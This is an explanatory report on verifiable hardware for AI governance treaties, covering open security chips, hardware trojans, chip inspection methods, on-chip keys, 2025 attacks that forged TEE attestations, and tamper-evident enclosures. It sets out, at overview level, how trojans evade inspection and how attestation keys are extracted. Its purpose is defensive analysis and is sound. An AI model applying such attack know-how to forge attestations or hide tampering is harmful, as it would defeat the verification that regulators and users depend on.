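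According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the four founders still form the committee that decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Some of them run AI data centres and could one day be provers, but outsiders can at least read what the committee approves.

Both projects support ownership transfer, which protects the buyer from the manufacturer by letting the buyer decide whose firmware the chip accepts. In AI governance, the buyer may be the party under suspicion, so a verifier would want the attestation to identify whoever controls the firmware.

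Huang describes the Baochip-1x in posts leading up to bunnie studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026). He couldn't afford to make his own 22-nanometre chip, a project he had estimated would cost more than $20 million, so he added an existing open processor, Vexriscv, to unused space on a chip that the company Crossbar was making at TSMC. By March 2026 he had given out hundreds of samples and expected a few thousand production chips.

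He argues that the closed parts are effectively wires, because whatever goes in should come out unchanged, and testers can check that it does. He admits that such testing can't rule out a back door that opens only in rare circumstances. In an earlier post on the project, he called the closed internal bus "the biggest red flag". That seems the better description, since every secret the processor uses may travel over the bus. The silicon also contains Crossbar's closed ARM processor, which is switched off in the Baochip version. A reader of the earlier post asked how buyers could be sure that nobody would switch it back on, and suspected that this would be hard to prove electrically.

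A newer project, COSMIC, aims to produce an open secure enclave by March 2028 with British government funding. According to Halfacree's *The COSMIC Project Aims to Deliver a CHERI-Powered Open Source Secure Enclave*, the design combines OpenTitan's root of trust with a larger processor that has CHERI's memory protection. So far, CHERI has mostly reached small devices and development boards such as Sonata. COSMIC's enclave would go inside chips that run a full operating system, but it would handle jobs such as managing keys, not running AI models.

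### The price of full openness

A designer can publish a chip's layout only if the factory has an open process design kit (PDK). In 2024, Flashbots found that the most advanced open PDK was for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. At 28 nanometres, the same chip could cost a twentieth as much and perform 5 to 10 times better in power or speed. Flashbots thought it realistic that some factories would open processes of about 28 nanometres within two years, because the secrets of those processes had lost most of their commercial value.

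No such kit seems to have appeared, but the 130-nanometre limit is out of date. In October 2025, the Chinese factory ICsprout released a kit for its 55-nanometre process. ECOS Team (2025), the research group that helped with the release, called it the first open kit at that size. ICsprout forbids using the kit for commercial mass production and expects to support only small test batches for teaching and research for the foreseeable future.

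The kit also came without a tool for generating memory blocks. Designers can build memory from ordinary logic gates, but this takes up much more space, which is awkward for a security chip that has to hold its whole program. Before the release, F-Si (2025), a foundation that promotes open chip design, reported prices of $1,400 to $5,600 per square millimetre. At those rates, a chip measuring four millimetres by four would cost between $22,400 and $89,600.

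Older chipmaking processes are cheaper to try. Tiny Tapeout's *wafer.space GF180* reports working chips from an open 180-nanometre process, with prices starting at $4,000 for 1,000 chips.

A reader of Huang's blog argued that trust matters more than speed in a security chip, and that a set of printing masks for an old process costs less than $90,000. Huang answered that a fully open chip would be hard to sell. Fitting enough memory on a chip made with an old process takes far more silicon, so he imagined a $200 chip open down to its transistors and a $5 chip open only down to its RTL. The $5 chip would also be faster and use less power. He guessed that 99.99% of users would choose it even if it were completely closed, provided that it came from a reputable company.

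Huang's argument is probably right for consumers but much weaker for AI data centres. An accelerator can cost $30,000 or more, so adding a $200 security chip would raise the price by less than 1%. The technical drawbacks are more serious. Huang thought chips made with the old processes were too slow for some newer cryptography, including methods designed to resist quantum computers. The larger circuits on these chips are also easier for attackers to probe, though they are easier for inspectors to examine too.

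### An open chip beside a closed one

An accelerator made at 55 nanometres would be far too slow and power-hungry, so proponents mostly want a small, open security chip beside a fast, closed one. Before the fast chip starts, the small chip can hash its firmware. It can also sign attestations and hold the key that decrypts a model's weights, which it might release only if the firmware has an approved hash. These tasks don't need much speed, and the design is small enough for people to study.

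A separate security chip can come from a different factory, including one with an open PDK, and inspectors can remove samples to examine. However, it communicates with the accelerator over wires on a circuit board, which an operator with physical access could tap or replace. The operator might then show the security chip the approved firmware while the accelerator loads another version. Encrypting the connection helps only if the accelerator can prove its identity, and another reader of Huang's blog pointed out that the main processor in such a pair generally has no secret of its own to do this with.

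Caliptra sits inside the fast chip, which avoids the exposed wires. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* calls it a "secure island" that starts the rest of the chip. But it comes from the same closed process as the circuits around it, and the company that designed those circuits also controls Caliptra's power supply and clock. Outsiders can read Caliptra's RTL but can't easily confirm that the chip contains it unaltered.

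A possible compromise is to put two pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package. The wires between them are short and hard to reach, and each chiplet can come from a different factory. The German research institute IHP has released an open kit for designing such packages, according to the Leibniz Association's *Open chiplet design*. The kit works with IHP's open process, so combining an open security chiplet with a commercial accelerator would still require the accelerator maker's cooperation.

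With any of these designs, a verifier still has to trust that the accelerator does what its firmware specifies. If an operator claims to serve only model M, behind a safety filter, the open chip can show that the accelerator started with genuine firmware and received weights with M's hash, but it doesn't check the accelerator's arithmetic. A hidden circuit could copy users' messages, or change M's answers whenever a certain pattern of numbers appeared, and the open chip would continue to sign accurate reports about the firmware. The same problem limits processors meant to enforce rules on AI chips.

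A regulator may accept that risk from an independent accelerator maker, but a rival government probably wouldn't, especially if the accelerator came from the other side's industry.

### Programmable chips as a substitute

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made of general-purpose logic blocks and switchable wires. Its owner configures it by loading a file, called a bitstream, that turns it into a processor or some other circuit. The owner can therefore compile the published RTL of a security chip and run it on an FPGA without having a new chip manufactured. Engineers have done this with OpenTitan. RISC-V International's *Adapting OpenTitan for open source FPGA prototyping and tooling development* (2023) describes how the firm Antmicro extended free design tools to read OpenTitan's code.

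FPGAs improve security mainly because the factory makes them before anyone has decided what to put in them. A saboteur who wanted to steal a key would have to guess which logic blocks would hold it, and the owner can move the key by recompiling the design with a different layout. Two governments could also buy FPGAs at random from ordinary distributors and load the same bitstream. If somebody later finds a flaw in the design, the owners can load a corrected version.

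Huang used an FPGA for this reason in Precursor, a pocket device that stores his passwords. The FPGA made Precursor expensive, which is partly why he wanted to move to a dedicated chip. FPGAs are also slow. He easily got a design with the open Vexriscv processor to run at 100 megahertz on a small FPGA, whereas the Vexriscv in the Baochip-1x runs at 350 megahertz.

An FPGA's own design is also closed. It could contain a back door that works regardless of what the owner loads, such as a hidden way to read out the whole configuration. Many vendors keep their bitstream formats secret, so the owner may have to trust the vendor's compiler too. The operator could also load a different bitstream, so the bitstream has to be checked at start-up, normally by a fixed circuit that the vendor designed. These problems may be tolerable for a few thousand security processors, but FPGAs are far too slow and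 costly to replace the accelerators.

### Does a public design help attackers?

Many security chip makers believe that publishing a design helps attackers. Even Flashbots, which favours openness, accepts that secrecy slows attacks and that public designs attract researchers whose discoveries embarrass the maker. Certification rules also reward secrecy. Huang adds that makers have a commercial reason for keeping designs secret, because a flaw found in a chip whose firmware cannot be updated may force them to recall millions of chips.

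Huang thinks secrecy makes sense for military equipment. A delay of a few days can matter in a war, and the owner tracks every device and would rather a captured one destroyed its secrets than revealed them. Bank cards and phones are different because manufacturers distribute them to millions of people, including criminals, and the secrets inside may stay valuable for years.

An AI data centre has some features of both. The verifier would rather have a signing key self-destruct than leak, and someone can keep track of each chip. But the operator may be the adversary and will have the chips for years, so keeping the design secret achieves little if it delays them by only a few months. Secrecy also prevents the verifier from examining the design, so openness seems clearly better here.

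The strongest argument against publishing a chip's design is that nobody can patch the circuits of a finished chip. A software developer may fix a published flaw within days, but a flaw in a chip's logic remains until the owner replaces the chip, unless new firmware can work around it. AI systems that search code for vulnerabilities can also search RTL, which further helps attackers. Designers can reduce the danger by publishing well before manufacture and running the same searches themselves. OpenTitan had been public for more than five years when production began in February 2025.

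OpenTitan still needed expert testing after five years of public development. Researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC attacked its trial and production chips with methods including laser pulses and precise measurements of leaked signals. Their work led to several hardening measures, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. The maker of a closed chip could have hired the same laboratory, so this is better evidence for physical testing than for openness. But because OpenTitan's design is public, a sceptic can give the same RTL to a different laboratory. That option is valuable here because Fraunhofer has since joined the OpenTitan coalition.

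## Checking that a finished chip matches its design

Buyers cannot tell from a published design whether the factory followed it. Anyone can check software by hashing the file just before running it, but nobody has an equivalent check for a chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* therefore treats "the design is secure" and "the factory followed the design" as separate assumptions.

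A chip can also be compromised before and after fabrication. The designer sends the factory a layout file, which engineers turn into masks, the stencils that print each layer. An intruder who gets into the file store, or a single employee with access to it, could change the layout. After fabrication, as many as ten parties may handle the chip during packaging and testing, according to Flashbots. Labels are weak evidence of which chip is inside a product. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, recalls dissolving the casings of memory cards labelled as the same Kingston product and finding a wide variety of chips inside.

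### What a hardware trojan can do

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip during design or manufacture. It might switch off memory protection, make random numbers predictable, leak secret data or disable the chip on command. A careful attacker adds a trigger, such as a particular 64-bit number passing through the processor, so that the chip behaves normally in tests. On a server meant to run only model M behind filter F, a trojan could let an ordinary program rewrite F in memory after the boot measurements, and the server would still produce valid attestations.

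In *IRIS*, a talk at a hacker conference, bunnie Huang sorted trojans into four levels by the price of the tools needed to find them.

| Level | Example | Tools to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A different chip under a false label | Under $1,000 |
| 1 | An extra block, such as memory that records network traffic | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 2 | 10 to 100 extra logic cells that bypass memory protection after a certain instruction | $10,000 to $100,000 |
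| 3 | A small wiring change that weakens a cipher | Over $1 million, or a new technique |

The wiring change is the most worrying example. A cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, and one common standard uses 14. If a few connections were altered, the chip would still run all 14 rounds and use the usual time and power, but only two of them would affect the result. A chip with the same change would still decrypt the messages correctly, and the encrypted text would look random to a casual observer.

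Huang says that almost nobody outside a few industries looks for anything above level 0, and that public companies keep quiet about problems they find because disclosure is bad for business. He estimates that a level 1 attack on a network chip would cost less than $300,000 to set up.

### Electrical tests

Almost every chip gets an electrical test before it leaves the factory. The usual method uses a scan chain, an extra path that connects the chip's storage cells. A tester loads a pattern of bits through the chain, runs the logic for one step and reads out the result. With enough patterns, the tester can work out what logic lies between the cells. Scan testing is cheap, doesn't harm the chip and is good at finding accidental defects.

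Scan testing is much weaker against a saboteur. Trying every value of a 64-bit trigger at a billion values a second would take nearly 600 years. An altered circuit can also include a copy of the original logic and use it only while the scan is running. Users can rarely run these tests anyway, because manufacturers keep the test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain permanently before sale.

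Testers can also compare a chip's power consumption or timing with that of a "golden" chip, one already known to be good. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that this typically misses a trojan more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has about 80 billion transistors, so a trojan of several million could go unnoticed. Measurements may have improved since 2015, but they would have to improve enormously to expose a change of a hundred gates. Establishing that the golden chip is good also requires some other method.

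### Infrared images of a chip in place

Huang's method, IRIS (infra-red, in situ), works because silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths slightly above 1,000 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors can detect a little of that light without the filter that normally blocks it. The inspector shines an infrared lamp on the back of a chip that is already soldered to its circuit board. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the metal closest to the transistors and forms an image in the camera.

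A manual set-up costs less than €300 and an automated one about €5,000, according to bunnie Huang's talk. The automated set-up can photograph a whole chip in minutes. Huang expects a few people to produce reference images with automated set-ups, and everyone else to use manual ones to compare their own chips with those images.

Infrared imaging has a resolution of about one micron, or 1,000 nanometres. The light's wavelength sets this limit, so a better camera won't remove it. How much an inspector can learn therefore depends on the chip's manufacturing process. On a 130-nanometre chip, bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* shows individual gates that line up with the design files, and an inspector has a reasonable chance of counting all of them. On a 22-nanometre chip, a gate may be only a few pixels across, but the inspector can still rule out extra logic larger than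 a couple of dozen flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

Infrared imaging is particularly good at ruling out hidden memory. A boot program can erase or hash all the memory in the design, but this doesn't help if the chip contains extra memory. A few extra kilobytes wouldn't noticeably change the size or power consumption of a chip like Huang's Baochip-1x. An attacker could also make the hidden memory respond only after a secret sequence of values, so a program that tried every address wouldn't find it.

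Even the smallest memory block is much larger than a micron, because it needs decoders and amplifiers around it. On bunnie studios, Huang explains how an inspector can count the blocks in an image and check that the number matches the RTL. The circuits that serve each column are also visible, so nobody could secretly widen a block. Individual rows are too small to see, but someone working from the chip's logic would still have trouble adding one. A memory with 1,024 addresses uses its address decoder fully, so even a few more addresses would require a visibly larger decoder. Someone at the factory who could redesign the memory itself might be able to add rows, and Huang thinks an image would probably reveal this at 22 nanometres but can't rule out that it would be missed. The inspection therefore reduces the possible hidden memory from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes, which is still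 enough for a copy of an encryption key.

The method can't detect changes in doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. It also reveals very little about the wiring above the lowest metal layer, so it would miss the weakened cipher. A determined attacker could add logic while keeping the number and apparent type of gates the same, though this might leave traces in the chip's timing or power consumption. The method also requires a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Many processors have one, but Intel's silicon scatters too much of the light. Some of the newest manufacturing processes put power wiring on the back of the chip, which would block the view.

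Huang proposes combining infrared images with scan chains, because each covers a weakness of the other. A trojan needs extra gates to give correct answers during a scan, and an image limits how many extra gates could go unnoticed. If the tests are complicated enough, any circuit that could fake the answers would be large enough to see. The idea is sensible, but nobody has yet proved a minimum size for such a circuit, and Huang calls the combined method probabilistic.

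### Electron microscopes

A scanning electron microscope can resolve features of a few nanometres, but only on an exposed surface. Technicians have to remove the chip from its package and grind or etch away the layers covering the transistors, which destroys the chip. A good microscope can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and preparing the chip takes skill, so this method is practical for universities, specialist firms and governments.

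The best evidence on how well this kind of check works comes from Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), in which a team checked four real chips against their layouts. The chips were already finished, so a colleague created 40 mismatches by altering the layouts instead. The analysts didn't know where these were. They took several thousand images of the chips, and an algorithm compared the images with the layouts, one standard cell (a ready-made logic gate or similar block) at a time. They found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000.

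All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images with a new algorithm that compares the positions of vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. The table covers the six changes on each chip that swapped one cell for another.

| Process | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Missed in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
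|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 6 | 0 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

The 2026 algorithm did badly on false alarms at 65 nanometres because it mistook bright specks in the images for vias.

A perfect score on these 24 changes would be misleading, because a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues searched for such pairs and found five at 28 nanometres with vias in identical positions, plus one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres. The cells in most of these pairs do opposite things. At 28 nanometres, for example, some inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0, have the same pattern of vias as some buffers, which leave the 1 unchanged.

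To find out what an attacker could do with this, they took the layout of Ibex, an open processor, and replaced two cells. This alarmingly small change made the circuit that checks whether a program may use protected resources always grant access. They tested the change only in simulation. The trojan is crude, since anyone who tried a forbidden operation would notice that it worked, and a version that stayed hidden until triggered would need many more changes.

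Sharper images wouldn't solve this problem, because the visible features are the same. Dorschel and colleagues expect it to get worse as features shrink, although their evidence includes only one 28-nanometre chip and nothing smaller. AI accelerators use processes of about 5 nanometres or less, so the Bochum results may not apply to them.

Designers can defend against this by excluding look-alike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five look-alike pairs, the processor's area, speed and power each got worse by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belonged in the design.

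Sources disagree on whether electron microscopes can detect changes in doping. Huang describes such changes as invisible to most methods, including electron microscopy, while Flashbots says that destructive methods have found them. They seem to disagree because special techniques can make doping visible, but applying them to a whole chip would be expensive. The Bochum images also cover only the lowest layers, so finding a change in the upper wiring would require removing and photographing every layer in turn.

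Another method, X-ray ptychography, can image the transistors and wiring in three dimensions without damaging the chip. It needs an X-ray source the size of a building, and Huang reports that imaging 20 cubic microns takes about three hours. Physicists may make it faster, but the chip would still have to travel to one of a few laboratories and back, and somebody could tamper with it on the way.

### How many chips to inspect

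Inspectors who destroy chips can examine only a sample. Suppose that somebody has altered a fraction *p* of a large fleet, and that an inspection catches an altered chip with probability *d*. One random inspection finds a trojan with probability *pd*, so it finds nothing with probability 1 − *pd*. All of *n* independent inspections find nothing with probability (1 − *pd*)<sup>n</sup>, which gives:

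**chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − pd)<sup>n</sup>**

The last column below assumes $30,000 for each destroyed accelerator and leaves out the cost of the inspection itself.

| Altered chips (p) | Detection rate (d) | Inspections for a 95% chance | Value of destroyed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 | $9 million |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | $18 million |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 | $90 million |
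| 0.1% | 50% | 5,990 | $180 million |

The number of inspections needed is about 3 divided by *pd*. It hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so sampling saves a lot of work for an operator with a million chips but much less for one with a few thousand. False alarms add to the work. The best result at 28 nanometres was 91 false alarms per chip, and at that rate someone would have to check about 27,000 suspicious cells after 299 inspections.

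The formula assumes that a second inspection could find what the first one missed. This is reasonable if the misses come from dust or blurred images, but not if the attacker used look-alike cells. Inspectors who can't recognise the swap on one chip won't recognise it on any other, in which case *d* is zero and no sample is large enough.

Sampling works best against sabotage of a whole production run, which Ansari considered the most worrying thing a state could do. A set of masks prints the same circuits on every chip, so a factory that alters the masks alters the entire run, and one good inspection is enough to detect the change. To alter only 1% of the chips, the factory would need a second set of masks and a way to mix the two kinds of chip.

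Sampling fails against an attacker who needs only one altered chip, for instance one that holds the key that decrypts a model's weights. If a fleet of 100,000 contains a single altered chip, 299 perfect inspections have a 0.3% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, inspectors would have to examine 95,000 chips, and doing so with an electron microscope would destroy them. The main reason to develop infrared inspection, despite its poor resolution, is that inspectors could check every chip and leave it usable.

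### Comparing chips from rival makers

A verifier can also run the same task on chips from two makers and compare the results. If both chips contain trojans but the saboteurs didn't cooperate, the trojans are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer at the same moment. The weakened cipher, which most microscopes would not reveal, would fail this test immediately because an unmodified chip with the same key would encrypt the same message differently. The comparison can continue while the chips do real work, so it can also expose a trojan with a trigger that testers would not have guessed.

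Repeating every task would double the computation, but a verifier could repeat a random 1%. By the same sampling formula, the verifier would have a 95% chance of catching an attacker who altered 299 answers, but only a 1% chance if the attacker altered just one.

This method detects only wrong answers, so it would miss a trojan that copies users' messages or a model's weights without changing any result. It is also harder to use for AI workloads, because accelerators round their results and different designs add numbers in different orders. Even chips without trojans therefore disagree slightly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker might hide tampering within them.

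Rival chip companies may also be less independent than they look. Nvidia and AMD design competing accelerators, but both rely on TSMC to make them, so a saboteur at TSMC might be able to tamper with both. Two governments that distrust each other would do better to compare a chip from each side's own industry, even if one chip is much slower.

### Designing chips that are easy to inspect

Most of the difficulties with inspection are easier to address before manufacture. A designer can leave the back of the silicon exposed and have it polished to a mirror finish, a common process that factories perform only on request. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, a sales page, advertises that the chip's package is designed for infrared inspection. It also helps to use an older manufacturing process and to publish the layout, so inspectors know what they should find.

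Designers can also force trojans to be bigger. Flashbots suggests duplicating important circuits and adding error checks, so that an attacker has to change several places at once. A designer can also combine self-test results with data from normal operation, which makes the right answers harder to fake. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits of such data would force a trojan on a 28-nanometre chip to cover several square microns, enough to alter an infrared image.

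These measures can conflict with protection against physical attack. Leaving the back of a chip exposed rules out some common defences, such as a layer of epoxy or a wire mesh that detects drilling. Scan chains give attackers another way to extract secrets, although a chip could let its buyer run the tests once and then disable them permanently. Someone who inspects a chip for personal use can add the epoxy afterwards. This is harder in an AI data centre, because the verifier wants to inspect the chip but also wants it sealed against its owner.

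### Why believe someone else's inspection?

Most people will never photograph a chip themselves, so they have to rely on inspectors, who might be lazy, bribed or afraid of the manufacturer. Flashbots outlines a procedure that relies less on any one inspector's honesty. The seller lists every chip in a public register, and a random draw assigns chips to inspectors, so a dishonest manufacturer can't send altered chips to a friendly inspector. Inspectors publish signed results. A second inspector checks every chip reported to contain a trojan and a random selection of those that passed. Another random draw then assigns the chips to buyers, which makes it hard to target a particular victim with an altered chip.

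The organisers could also plant chips that should fail inspection. If 1% of the chips are planted, an inspector who approves everything without looking has a 95% chance of approving at least one planted chip within 299 chips. Flashbots would like the inspectors to come from different countries and kinds of organisation, and suggests that inspectors put down a deposit. The procedure is only a sketch, and its designers have not specified how to choose the inspectors or settle disputes.

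Checking a chip against its design also depends on inspections that leave the chip intact. Inspection with an electron microscope destroys the chip, so nobody can repeat it, and it is hard to prove that a set of images came from a particular chip. A dishonest inspector could hide a trojan, or frame a manufacturer with pictures of a fake one.

Rival states could inspect chips separately. Each would draw its own random sample from the same batch and examine it with its own microscopes, so neither would have to trust the other's report. Both would need the chip's layout, which the factory may refuse to share. The state hosting the factory would probably also know more about which changes the other state's microscopes miss.

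Assigning chips to buyers at random protects an honest buyer from a dishonest factory, but does little when the buyer is the suspect. An AI company could accept a thousand inspected chips and replace some of them after the inspectors leave. Flashbots suggests inspecting a random selection of chips again every few months. This would discourage replacement, but inspectors would have to take the heat sinks off working machines. They would also need to recognise each chip, normally by its secret key, and no image can show whether somebody copied that key during manufacture.

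## Keys, and machines whose owner is the adversary

A verifier in another country can't see the chip behind an attestation, only the chip's signature. Anyone with a copy of the chip's private key can sign a report without the chip and fill in any measurements they like. An operator who extracts the key from one server can run any model on an ordinary machine, report the approved hashes for model M and filter F, and pass every check. Users also lose their privacy, as Flashbots points out, because the operator can decrypt their messages with a key that users believe is locked inside secure hardware.

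Verifiers accept a key because the chip's maker has certified it. A forger who controls the certificate service can therefore certify a key that has never been inside a chip, without needing a real chip's key.

A chip may also derive several signing keys from one secret. AMD's server processors, for example, derive a separate key for each firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind these keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Anyone who has that secret can compute the key for every version, which makes the version check useless.

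### Three ways to make a key

| How the chip gets its key | Who could keep a copy | What the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer generates it and writes it into the chip | The manufacturer, and anyone who gets into its records | That the manufacturer destroyed every copy |
| A random-number source on the chip generates it | Anyone who can predict the source or read the chip's storage | The source and the storage |
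| The chip derives it from its own physical variations | Anyone who reads it out before the chip's protections are active | That the variations are unpredictable, and that the circuits handling the key don't leak it |

The first method, key injection, is common, and Intel's SGX relies on a secret injected this way. Flashbots rejects it because no inspection of the chip could reveal whether the manufacturer kept a copy of the key.

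Apple's Secure Enclave uses the second method. A circuit turns electrical noise into random numbers, and the chip stores one permanently as its key, usually by burning tiny fuses. Designers can wire the storage so that only the random-number source can write to it. They can also delay generating the key until the chip reaches its buyer, so that nobody who handles the chip during packaging and testing has a key to copy.

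Testers can check whether the source's output looks random, but a competent saboteur could pass that test with a circuit that encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. The resulting numbers look random to anyone who doesn't know the key. Fuses are also relatively large, so someone with a good microscope may be able to read them.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives the key each time the chip powers up instead of storing it. Two transistors with the same design respond slightly differently to the same voltage, and no factory can control or copy these differences. A PUF circuit measures them and derives the same key from them each time. Heat and voltage disturb the measurements, so the circuit needs error correction. If each bit had a 5% chance of being wrong, an uncorrected 128-bit key would be right only about once in 700 attempts.

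*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* favours PUFs over fuses but warns that researchers still need to establish their limits. Machine-learning attacks have succeeded against PUFs designed to give very many different responses. The simpler kind, which produces only a few keys, is already common in commercial devices. Its main weakness is that the key exists as soon as the factory finishes the chip, so someone on the production line might read it before the protections are active. Flashbots therefore suggests combining a PUF with a random-number source, so that an attacker would need to obtain two secrets.

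None of these methods prevents false certificates. For hardware that rival states would share, *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (2025) suggests that every party monitoring the manufacturing publish its own list of the chips' public keys. Anyone could compare the lists, and a key that appeared on only one would be suspect.

### The threats chip makers had in mind

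Intel and AMD designed their server TEEs to protect cloud customers from hostile software, whether it comes from another customer, an intruder or the cloud company's own administrators. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) notes that the threat models for this kind of computing have always excluded physical attacks.

That exclusion makes sense if the cloud company protects its buildings. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's system, as saying that the technology was never a good way to avoid trusting the host. In her view, the technology is meant to make forcing a cloud company to hand over customers' data too expensive. A cloud company that stole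 from its customers would also risk losing a multi-billion-dollar business if one employee talked.

The essay argues that governments could still get around this by legal means, because Intel and AMD almost certainly keep root key material for the processors they ship, and an American agency could secretly demand it. The essay calls this speculative, and it is unclear whether the order it describes, a demand for records, would cover signing keys. But a rival government is unlikely to wait for proof before refusing to rely on those keys.

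Under a treaty, the inspected party owns the building, employs the guards and decides who may open a server. Its security measures keep out inspectors as well as thieves, and it can tamper with its machines for as long as it likes.

### What researchers showed in 2025

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that physical access to a server's memory could reveal information about a protected program. Three results in autumn 2025 were more serious, and the equipment they required was cheap.

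| Result | Products affected | What failed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven and Birmingham) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Mostly integrity | About $50 |
| WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Mainly confidentiality, and through it attestation | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Confidentiality and attestation | Under $1,000 |

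TEE.fail matters most for AI because it affects current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers obtained attestation keys even from fully updated machines that Intel's system classed as trustworthy. In one demonstration, they signed a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

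The researchers also defeated the protection on Nvidia's accelerators. That protection depends on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, so a forged report from the processor let them run AI workloads unprotected and still pass the checks. An operator could use the same weakness to claim that every answer passed through F when F wasn't running.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix this, according to SC Media. Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD took the same view. A patch alone couldn't fix the weakness, because it lies in how the processor's circuits encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware. Intel once sold a version of SGX for personal computers that resisted this class of attack, but discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

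*SecDDR* (2022) proposed putting keys and certificates in memory modules so that the processor could authenticate the modules. This would protect the connection between the processor and memory, but it would add the memory manufacturer to the trusted computing base.

The vendors' answer is defensible for ordinary cloud customers, since an attacker still has to get into the building and open a server. It doesn't help a treaty inspector, because the adversary there already owns the machines. Blockchain networks also found the answer inadequate, even though they generally want anyone to be able to join. According to the Ritual employee's essay, every network that published a response to the attacks either already required more than a valid attestation or began to.

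Side channels can also leak secrets. A program's timing, power consumption and use of shared parts of the processor all depend slightly on the data it handles, so an observer can sometimes infer the data from them. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) describes many of these leaks as inherent in modern high-performance processors, and reports that they can expose attestation keys as well as users' data. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, which extracted a model's weights through a side channel in 2024. Processor makers can often issue updates that reduce the leaks software can exploit. Designers of small security chips can go further with masking, which splits each secret into random pieces so that observing only some of them reveals nothing. Masking takes extra circuitry, so it suits a circuit that signs reports much better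 than an entire accelerator.

### Seals and enclosures

If the chip can't protect itself from its owner, inspectors can try to protect the space around it. The cheapest tools are seals and cameras, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear material. Most data centres have cameras, but inspectors would need recordings that the operator couldn't edit. Some Cold War seals could be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators undetected.

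A tamper-evident enclosure is a box that shows permanent signs if anyone opens it. It needs no battery and doesn't damage the equipment, but someone has to inspect it in person. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that data centres could have a basic version within one to three years.

A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts by itself. Sensors monitor a fine conductive mesh in the walls, and others detect changes in temperature, light, radiation or voltage. A battery keeps them working if somebody cuts the power. The right reaction depends on what the enclosure is protecting:

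- To protect secrets, it erases the keys and data. The verifier also has to learn about the intrusion, so each accelerator might send a regular signal that all is well, and inspectors would investigate any that fell silent.
- To stop the owner from using the accelerator without the agreed checks, it has to disable the chip permanently. Capacitors could do this by sending too much voltage through the chip, and engineers could add them to existing products. Fuses spread throughout the chip might work better, but the chip's designer would have to include them from the start.

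A false alarm could therefore destroy an accelerator worth $30,000.

A third kind of enclosure has a PUF built into its wall. The device derives its key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the wall, so drilling through the wall changes the mesh and destroys the key. The device can then no longer sign attestations, so a valid signature is evidence that the wall is intact. This design needs no battery.

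But deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so a fast attack might succeed before the device detected it. Losing the key also doesn't stop the accelerator from computing, unless it needs the key to decrypt something essential, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that one employee of the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy of the firmware, which would work on every device.

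### Why AI hardware is hard to enclose

Banks and governments have used tamper-responsive hardware for decades to protect cryptographic keys. A US government standard, FIPS 140, grades such devices from level 1 to level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found only four products at level 4, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers extracted a key from an older IBM model. The makers reveal little about how the protections work, so a foreign government would have trouble judging them.

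These products are also much easier to seal than an accelerator. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, and every opening for air or liquid cooling is a possible way in for an attacker. A thin enclosure could fit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to conduct heat very well. Air could pass through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and radio sensors could detect changes to the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

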